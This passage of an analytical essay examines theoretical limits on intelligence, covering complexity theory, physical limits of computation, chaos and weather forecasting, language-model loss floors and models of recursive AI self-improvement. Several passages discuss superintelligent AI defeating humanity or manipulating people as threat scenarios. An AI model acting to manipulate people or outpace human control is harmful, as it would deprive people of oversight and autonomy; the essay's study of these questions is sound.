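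The argument also assumes that a small advantage brings a small reward. Gwern's counterexample is a match between the chess program Komodo and Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The 2016 ratings gave Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If no game is drawn, those odds give Komodo a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Chess is hard for both players, so we can't infer from its difficulty how far ahead one of them can get. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who makes a similar point about P and NP. If there are problems in NP that no computer can solve quickly, human brains might well have the same limit, and robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

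The record so far supports Gwern. Communications of the ACM's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* describes how better algorithms, machine learning and hardware now help with many NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as anything in NP). Computational Complexity goes further and credits AI and other advances with most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP. In mathematics, *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues from computability and complexity theory that finding proofs is inherently hard. That is true for arbitrary statements, because deciding whether a statement has a proof is as hard as the halting problem. But mathematicians choose which statements to work on, and AI has proved important theorems since that paper, although the general result still holds.

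Gwern's case is weaker when a task requires an exact answer and the typical problem is as hard as the worst. If the best method takes 2^n steps, a million times more computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about 20, for an AI or anyone else. The LessWrong post *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* mostly agrees with Gwern but describes complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances". That seems right. Complexity theory can limit performance on particular tasks, but deriving a limit on general intelligence would also require knowing how much those tasks count towards it.

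### The best program for a given machine

Υ ignores computing time, so an agent could score highly by methods that no real machine could finish. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes the machine into account, which they called *bounded optimality*. Choose a machine M, a class of environments E and a way U of scoring what happens. The best program is then

l* = arg max over l in L_M of V(l, M, E, U),

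where L_M is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected score when M runs program l.

One of their examples was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds, and the machine must sort each one before the next arrives. One program takes a second per letter and gets 80 percent right. Another would get 95 percent right but takes three seconds, so it misses every deadline and scores zero. If these are the only two programs, the highest possible score on this machine is 80 percent. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program takes a second and a half, so it meets the deadline and the highest possible score rises to 95 percent.

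In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made the agent part of its environment. Their agent is a string of bits, up to a fixed length, in the environment's memory. The environment runs the string and can alter or erase it. The best agent is the string with the highest expected value, given its designers' beliefs about the world. This definition needs no separate rule about computing time, because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks.

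A fixed machine with b bits of memory can hold only 2^b different programs, so any numerical measure of those programs has a maximum. In general, no computable predictor is best because someone can always add another rule, but on a finite machine the added rules eventually no longer fit in memory.

Even 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 programs, far too many to find the best one by testing each. Which program scores highest still depends on the choice of tasks and weights. But if a larger or faster machine can do everything the old one could, its ceiling is at least as high, so how far the ceiling can rise depends on how large and fast a machine can be.

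## What limits does physics set?

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculates how fast a computer could run and how much it could store if the laws of physics were the only limits. His example is an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He doesn't explain how to build one, and he warns that nobody may ever reach its limits.

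### Energy and speed

To compute anything, a machine has to change from one state to a clearly different one, as when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least

πħ / 2E

seconds for such a change, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10^(−34) joule-seconds. A machine with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Using more processors doesn't raise the limit. Two processors with half the energy each run at half the speed.

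Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, performs about 2 × 10^15 using 16-bit numbers. Lloyd counts elementary steps such as flipping one bit, and a 16-bit multiplication takes very roughly a thousand of them. Counted in these steps, the brain and the chip both fall short of Lloyd's limit by a factor of about 10^32.

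Most of this gap exists because nearly all the energy in a chip or a brain is in the form of its particles' mass. Releasing it would take something like a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limit for the ultimate laptop lower than Lloyd's, by a factor of a thousand if it performs many operations in parallel and by a factor of a billion if it performs them one at a time.

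### Information in a region

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, it is

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. A sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain could hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. In LeCun's counting argument, an actual brain comes to about 3 × 10^15. The B200 has a memory of about 1.5 × 10^12 bits.

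Lloyd estimates that the ultimate laptop could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, much less than Bekenstein's limit. To store that much, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at nearly a billion degrees. Storing one bit per nucleus would avoid this and give about 10^25 bits. Lloyd thinks the limits on memory may be easier to approach than those on speed.

Black holes reach Bekenstein's limit exactly, but a small one would still make a poor memory. A one-kilogram black hole would be so tiny that it could hold only about 4 × 10^16 bits, roughly ten times the estimate for a brain. It would evaporate in about 10^(−19) seconds, after at most 10^32 operations.

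### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. The information in the bit can't simply vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, according to *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016). Erasing a terabyte would then cost about 24 billionths of a joule.

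The B200 uses about 1,000 watts, or 4 × 10^(−13) joules per arithmetic operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, that is about 150,000 times the minimum. The brain uses about 20 watts. If one signal at a synapse amounts to erasing a single bit, that is around a million times the minimum or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a figure of about a million in 2021. The blogger Jacob Cannell objected that a synapse does something more like a multiplication, which needs far more energy than a simple switch, and that moving signals uses most of the energy anyway. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to Cannell. If Cannell is right, machines have less room to beat the brain on energy efficiency, but they can still outperform it by using more energy.

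Landauer's limit is lower for a colder computer, though refrigeration uses energy too. A computer could also avoid the limit by never erasing information. The usual AND operation loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation with reversible steps like this one, so in principle computing doesn't have to use up energy.

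Reversible computers still make errors in practice, and correcting an error means erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that even if the ultimate laptop made only about one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10^26 watts to correct its errors, which is roughly the total power output of the Sun.

### Size and delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a large machine have to wait for data from each other. The table shows how many steps a processor running at two billion steps per second takes while light crosses machines of different sizes.

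| Machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Steps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop | 10 cm | 0.3 billionths of a second | Less than 1 |
| Data centre | 300 m | 1 millionth of a second | 2,000 |
| Machine the size of the Earth | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds | 85 million |
| Machine as wide as the Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 2 trillion |

Brains also face signal delays, on a smaller scale. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine 450 kilometres across could therefore send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can, if its signals travelled at the speed of light.

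Signal delay matters more as processors get faster. In the ultimate laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so distant parts would have to work almost independently. That is fine for a job that divides easily, such as checking a long list of candidates, but a serious handicap when each step depends on the result of the last. Compressing the machine reduces the delay, but enough compression turns it into a black hole. A larger machine can store more and do more in total, but it takes longer to combine its parts' results into one decision.

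The speed of light limits how large a single machine can usefully be when its task has a deadline. If it has to answer a question within a second, a part more than 150,000 kilometres from where the question arrives can't contribute, because a signal would take more than a second to get there and back. A bigger machine could still house many separate agents. Hutter notes that a larger society might make more inventions, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals are involved in a decision and how intelligent it is.

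### A year of brute-force search

A one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's limit for a year would perform about 1.7 × 10^58 operations. Suppose it uses them to try every combination of a lock with a row of on-off switches. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations. Even if each try takes only one operation, the computer would be guaranteed to open a lock with 193 switches, but not one with 194.

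| Computer | Operations | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 for a year | 7 × 10^22 | 75 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter for a year, one bit per nucleus | 3 × 10^47 | 157 |
| A kilogram at Lloyd's limit for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 |
| Ten kilograms at Lloyd's limit for a year | 1.7 × 10^59 | 196 |
| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 398 |

Ten times the matter adds only about three switches. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of tries, but that would at most double the number of switches.

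Now suppose the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position. Anyone can then open the 193-switch lock in at most 193 tries by working along the row. Using even this small amount of feedback helps more than all the extra computing power that physics allows. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that, in AI, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly all realistic domains, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

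So we can't infer from a limit on operations how much intelligence those operations can produce. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. By 2025 the largest AI training runs had used more than a hundred times as many, and the models were still worse than people at many things. Genewein and colleagues list the limits on speed, storage, energy and signals among the fundamental limits on superintelligence, but say that such limits don't make it easy to predict whether it could, for example, cure ageing.

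### The whole universe as a computer

The last row of the table comes from Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*. He multiplies the density of matter by the volume that light has had time to cross since the Big Bang, converts the result to energy and applies the same speed limit. Over the universe's whole history, this gives

(t / t_P)²,

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds. The answer is about 10^120 operations. The matter could store about 10^90 bits, or perhaps 10^120 if gravity can store information too, though Lloyd cautions that nobody has the theory needed to be sure. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed roughly 10^31 operations.

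Lloyd's limit applies to the computation the universe could have done so far. In his model, the total grows with the square of the universe's age, because more matter comes into view as time passes. The model leaves out the universe's accelerating expansion, which eventually puts distant matter out of reach, so the formula can't be extended indefinitely into the future.

### From operations to intelligence

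Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, turns Lloyd's figure into a limit on discovery. He imagines a learner that looks for a program to explain its data by running all possible programs and giving shorter ones more time. If the right program is H bits long and takes t steps to run, the search takes up to about

t · 2^(H+1)

steps. Setting this equal to 10^120, with t = 1, gives an H of about 398. Özkural concludes that nothing in the universe could be sure of discovering a law more complex than about 400 bits without prior information. He adds that the basic laws of physics may be simpler than that.

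This is the same calculation as the one for the silent lock, and it has the same weakness. Finding a 1,000-bit theory in one go would take around 10^301 steps. But if the theory has ten 100-bit parts, and the learner can confirm each before looking for the next, the total is about 10^31 steps. A kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's rate could do that in about a billionth of a second. Özkural recognises this, and takes the limit as a sign of how important it is to build on earlier learning. He argues that a perfect learner of this general kind could solve any problem we would want an AI to solve. That supports using it as a model of intelligence, but it doesn't show that an intelligent machine would have to search blindly, so the 400 bits aren't a ceiling on intelligence.

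In a later paper, Özkural (2017), *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, defines intelligence as the ability to solve prediction problems and proposes the measure

Υ_O(π) = Σ 2^(−H(μ)) · Ψ(μ, π).

Here π is a physical machine, the sum runs over every source of data μ in the observable universe, H(μ) is the source's complexity, and Ψ is how well the machine's models fit the data. The score would be highest for an imaginary machine that could do the uncomputable parts of the task exactly. For real machines, Özkural says that the amount of computation they use limits Ψ. This is the crucial step from physics to intelligence, but he gives it only one sentence and no formula for how Ψ depends on the amount of computation. More search can find more models, but if one short program explains the data, finding it may provide a large share of the available score, and another 10^50 operations might then add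 very little.

Özkural also has to explain why prediction is enough, since an intelligent agent has to act. He answers that an agent can predict the total future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest total, and that all the intelligence is in the predicting. But a chess player can know every rule and still find it extremely hard to work out the best move. Treating the choice of move as a prediction problem is legitimate, but it moves the whole difficulty of planning into the predictor.

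More recent proposals measure intelligence per unit of energy. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, uses Landauer's principle to derive minimum energy costs for intelligent systems. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) makes the score explicit as

I = Σ w · p,

where p is how well the system does on a task, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of that task. This is Legg and Hutter's measure cut down to a finite list of tasks. The energy cost depends on how many bits the system erases, multiplied by a factor for how far its hardware is from Landauer's minimum. *Bits per Joule*, a LessWrong post, describes two similar ratios, one for how efficiently a system learns and one for how efficiently it controls its surroundings.

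The step from energy to intelligence is more explicit in these ratios than in Özkural's work, because someone has to choose the tasks and weights before calculating anything. The ratios can give the minimum energy a particular algorithm needs to reach a given score. But another algorithm might reach the same score while erasing far fewer bits, and Landauer's principle doesn't determine the fewest bits any algorithm would have to erase. The highest possible score is the sum of the weights, so it depends on whoever chose them and would be the same under any laws of physics.

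## What limits do missing information and unpredictable events set?

A computer running at the limits of physics could still conclude only what its evidence supports. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand, the best possible reasoner gives heads a probability of one half. More computing power wouldn't improve that estimate, but seeing the coin would. How much missing evidence limits intelligence depends partly on how much more a better reasoner could learn from the evidence people already have.

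### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a more intelligent system could learn far more from the same information than we do. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. Stars around the galaxy start to brighten or dim, one per second, in a pattern that looks like a message. The message stops after a month and a half, or about four million bits. The leading theory is that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later, people learn from a second picture that the objects move, and from a third they learn about acceleration. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what will arrive.

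Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that there is a limit, because on average one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But he sees no reason to expect this limit to be near human performance.

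*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that three webcam frames wouldn't be enough, even though an uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about seven million bits. The first frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, marks near its middle move further than marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that its speed is changing. But more data doesn't always provide more information. Frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the 2,000 before it, and a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on shows nothing of the scene.

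In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but no webcam could detect the attraction between two apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10^(−12) newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. On video, the apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to assume an enormous mass out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and protection from draughts.

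titotal also played a trick on readers. The pictures of an apple and some grass in the post were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. So a world without either theory can produce such pictures.

More thinking can't make up for missing information. If two theories predict a frame equally well, then by Bayes' rule seeing that frame doesn't change their relative odds. A theory that starts out a thousand times as probable as its rival is still a thousand times as probable after a million such frames.

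Yudkowsky says only that the machine would be considering relativity, which is a weaker claim than the one titotal attacks. But the machine could do that without a camera, by listing every short set of equations. In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader suggests that relativity might be at least as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved spaces. Even if that's right, relativity's high probability would come from the prior, not from the apple. Another reader notes that the machine would also have to work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and describing these takes far more bits than describing the laws of physics.

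So titotal is right about the three frames, but Yudkowsky may still be right that people waste most of their evidence. titotal grants that no real AI would have so little data. The training data of a model trained on the scientific literature would include the records of Mercury's orbit, which first gave astronomers a reason to doubt Newton's theory.

### The prediction horizon

Good evidence about the present may still say little about the future. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in the initial measurement, Δ the largest error that is acceptable in the forecast, and λ the rate at which errors grow. The forecast is then useful for a time of about

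T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every day, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If the initial error is a thousandth of the acceptable error, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten more days. As *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* points out, the horizon depends mainly on λ, because it varies only with the logarithm of the initial error. *Predictability* warns that the formula is too simple for real systems, partly because errors grow faster at some times than at others.

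In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths bounce off at different angles and move further apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the distance between their paths by at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the size of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Aiming more precisely than an atom's width doesn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then makes the ball's velocity less certain.

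That limit holds for any intelligence, and it is well above what people can do. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. With equipment a million times more precise, a machine could place the ball with atomic precision and predict roughly four times as far ahead.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more broadly in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some tasks leave little room above human performance because even a superintelligence would be bad at them, whereas tic-tac-toe leaves none because it is easy. Predicting a person may be one of these hard tasks. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if whole brains do too, a machine couldn't reliably foresee how someone would respond to what it said. They suggest that this would make people harder to manipulate, but they consider the question of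 whether whole brains are chaotic partly unsolved.

Manipulation may not require that kind of prediction. A swindler who fools one person in a hundred can write to a million people without knowing which of them will answer. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details aren't. But the statistics of more complicated systems can also change unpredictably, and nobody has shown how far that applies to people.

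### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

If measurements could improve forever, the formula's horizon T would grow without limit, though slowly. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect weather prediction to be more limited than this. Small disturbances grow faster than large ones, and their errors spread to larger scales. Each improvement in measurement leaves errors at a smaller scale, where they grow faster, so it extends the horizon by less than the one before. The last column below is an invented example of this pattern.

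| Initial error as a share of the acceptable error | Days, if errors always double daily | Days, if each improvement gains half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10 | 10 |
| One millionth | 20 | 15 |
| One billionth | 30 | 17.5 |
| Approaching zero | No limit | Approaching 20 |

Most meteorologists have put the limit for forecasting the real atmosphere at about two weeks. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested this with some of the most detailed physics-based models available, running forecasts from starting states that differed by only a tenth of the usual measurement uncertainty. After 15 days the forecasts had nothing useful in common. For January 2016, when northern Europe had a severe cold spell, one run predicted slightly warmer weather than normal there and extreme cold over most of the United States.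 Useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead at the time, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend them by up to five days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared its forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. Forecasts from the adjusted starting states had 86 percent less error at ten days. In a smaller set with longer optimisation, forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

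Finding each starting state required knowing the weather that followed, so this method can't forecast weather that hasn't happened yet. The adjustments might also have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on that day.

Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this doubt. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87 percent. If adjusting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting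 state, the improvement from adjusting the starting state doesn't show that the starting state was the problem. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit in the atmosphere, and ask where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins.

AI models may be poorly suited to answering this question because they don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that even recent models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts have difficulty reproducing it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They trained AI models on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only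 on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but missed the rapid growth of errors. Models trained on the full data reproduced the growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days when it moves forward 24 hours at a time, but for only 2.0 days when it moves one hour at a time. Some of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But the results suggest that an AI model can forecast large weather systems well by learning the average effect of small ones without tracking them.

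The two-week limit is therefore less secure than it looked, since the evidence for it comes largely from physics-based models that may exaggerate the effect of small errors. But nobody has refuted it. We can't learn what fast-growing errors do in the real atmosphere from a model that lacks them, and nobody yet knows how to find the improved starting states before the weather happens.

### The unpredictable part of a text

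Language models have a measured limit of this kind. During training they predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and their *loss* is the average surprise at what comes next. If a model gave the actual next token a probability p, its surprise is −ln p. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which researchers call the irreducible loss.

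E is an estimate of the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who predicts what comes next from only the earlier text. A fair coin has a similar limit. Giving heads and tails equal probability leads to an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss, and no method does better in the long run. Text is more predictable than coin tosses, but a writer who has typed "My sister's name is" could still continue in many ways.

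Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of the data from a graph in the original paper, found that the original formula fit it poorly, and re-estimated E at about 1.82. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula puts the loss 0.25 above the limit, and the corrected one puts it 0.16 above. The correction reduced the apparent room for improvement by more than a third. Both values of E are specific to one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens.

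E limits how well anyone can do this task, but it is weak evidence about the limits of intelligence. A reader who knows the writer's sister can predict her name without being any more intelligent. A large gain in ability can also lower average loss only slightly. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and only ten of them require real insight. A model that becomes certain of those ten, after giving each a probability of 5 percent, lowers its average loss on the proof by only 0.03. Some text is predictable only to a reader far more capable than any person. If a page gives a 600-digit number and then its two prime factors, an ideal reader would predict the factors perfectly because the number determines them, but nobody knows how to work them out on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

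### Questions and opponents that defeat any reasoner

David Wolpert showed in 2008 that even with perfect measurements, no machine could know everything about the universe it is in. His proof covers any device that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question, whether it works by observing, remembering or calculating. No such device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it didn't answer "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because it did.

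The halting problem concerns what programs can calculate, but Wolpert's argument would apply even to a device that could solve it, and whether or not the universe is deterministic. He also proved that two devices that can be set up independently can't both be able to infer each other's answers, much as two players of matching pennies can't both predict each other's choices.

Wolpert's theorem rules out omniscience but does not establish how much a device must miss. Another device could easily answer the question that the first cannot, and an agent rarely needs to know what it is about to say. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how intelligent a system could be in practice.

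Games set more ordinary limits. Even a perfect player can't beat a competent one at tic-tac-toe. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone facing an opponent who picks each option at random with equal probability will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third. A superintelligence would do no better than a player who always chooses rock. People are bad at choosing randomly, so a good predictor can still gain an advantage over most of them. A robot at the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan wins without predicting anything. It uses a high-speed camera to detect which shape the person's hand is forming, and responds before the person can notice.

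### Acting instead of predicting

The robot illustrates the main objection to arguments from unpredictability, which is that a limit on prediction need not limit performance. Heninger concedes that some people are very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He takes this as support for his view that chaos limits skill. But a comment on LessWrong's copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that he has proved a limit on prediction, not on scores. Another comment there says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired.

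The arithmetic of the three disks supports the reply. Suppose a device nudges the ball after every bounce so that it leaves each disk no more than a tenth of a millimetre off course. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk, where the device corrects it. The device can keep the ball on course this way for a million bounces, although without it nobody could predict the thirteenth. Reducing an error by a factor of five takes about 2.3 bits of new information, so the device needs at least that much per bounce. It has to gather information as fast as the chaos makes its old measurements useless, but it never has to predict more than one bounce ahead.

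Engineers already work this way. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is highly unstable, and fast control systems keep it in place by correcting it continually. Even a very crude method can be enough. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. The long LessWrong comment concludes from such examples that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. That favours machines, which can react much faster than people.

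The comment also claims that controlling an unstable system gives you a lot of power because small pushes have large effects. This is true only within the prediction horizon. To stop a hurricane with a tiny push two months earlier, you would have to know which push to give, and chaos makes that impossible to work out.

An agent can often choose a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable parts of its environment. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable system asked to solve a problem would look for such plans. In the simplest case, one door leads to total chaos and another to the highest possible reward. The best agent always takes the second door, without needing to learn anything about the first. Chaos lowers the maximum score only if the tasks make rewards depend on it.

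*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if planning were impossible wherever the world is chaotic, people couldn't plan either. To show that machines can't get far ahead of us, someone would have to show that we have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is, and that the rest can't be controlled or avoided. According to the post, there is no good reason to believe this. Weather forecasting is evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues report that the average five-day forecast of an Atlantic storm's track in 2016 was more accurate than the two-day forecast had been in 1990. Three more days of warning is enough time to move people out of a hurricane's way, even though nobody can steer it.

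## Which limit would be reached first?

Storm forecasts are still improving, so they haven't yet reached the limit set by chaos. Similarly, something more ordinary could stop AI progress long before physics or chaos does. Ord lists six places where recursive self-improvement might stop. This is a loop in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, but slower progress could reach the same limits.

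- *Intelligence itself.* Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose unbalanced games and would find some predictions impossible.
- *Intelligence per unit of resource.* Even with the best hardware and algorithms, a system has only so much matter and energy to work with. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- *The hardware paradigm.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
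- *The algorithmic paradigm.* The best possible neural network may get much less out of a computer than some other method would.
- *Training data.* The data people have, or could gather in time, contain little about many subjects, especially things that are hard to put into words.
- *Earlier stalls.* Progress may stop because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

Only a limit on intelligence itself would apply to every agent. A new kind of chip would raise the hardware limit, a better method than neural networks would raise the algorithmic limit, and new instruments could supply missing data. These limits may be very far apart. For example, a leading AI chip of 2025 is about 10^32 times slower than the physical limit for a kilogram of matter.

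Ord complains that people discussing self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence. They then predict what the resulting AI would do by treating it as omniscient or perfectly rational. Someone who reasoned this way about chess would assume that the best current program plays perfectly and conclude that no future program could beat it. If progress can stop below those limits, two AI systems that improve themselves from different starting points may end at different levels, and we could infer little about what one could do from the level the other reached.

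### A ceiling on level and a floor on time

Ord starts from the equation

Ȧ = f(A),

where A is capability, Ȧ is the rate at which it grows, and f describes how much current capability contributes to further progress. If f(A) = kA, growth is exponential. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. A model of this kind can still be useful for a while, as long as people remember that it must fail before the infinity.

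To make growth level off, he subtracts a damping term:

Ȧ = f(A) − g(A).

At first g is close to zero, but it eventually catches up with f, and growth stops where the two are equal. The damping could come from a system having less room to improve as it approaches perfection. It could also come from the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complicated system, which might stop growth well short of any optimum.

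In logistic growth, with f(A) = kA and g(A) = kA²/K, the damping can become visible only late. Suppose capability can be measured on a meaningful scale, where it starts at 1, initially doubles every year and has a ceiling of a million.

| Year | Level without a ceiling | Level with a ceiling of 1,000,000 | Growth over the past year, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 99.9% |
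| 15 | 32,800 | 31,700 | 97% |
| 18 | 262,000 | 208,000 | 79% |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 512,000 | 49% |
| 22 | 4,190,000 | 807,000 | 19% |
| 25 | 33,600,000 | 971,000 | 3% |

After 15 years the two levels differ by about 3 percent, far less than the uncertainty in METR's time horizons. Ten years later, growth has almost stopped. A ceiling of a billion would postpone the slowdown by only about ten years.

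A limit on speed works differently. In 1985 Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. In his scenario, computer speed first doubles in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when speed becomes infinite.

Now suppose that no round of improvement can take less than a month. The first five doublings go as before and take just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth per year, but it still remains finite at every date. A minimum time per round therefore limits how quickly speed can grow. It would take a ceiling to limit how high speed eventually gets, and growth could still be very fast before reaching it.

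Ord thinks a floor of this kind is particularly likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of model training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks it plausible that growth speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, settles into a fast exponential at machine speed, and then levels off at a ceiling. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth at machine speed would be linear.

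### Good, Chollet and Yudkowsky

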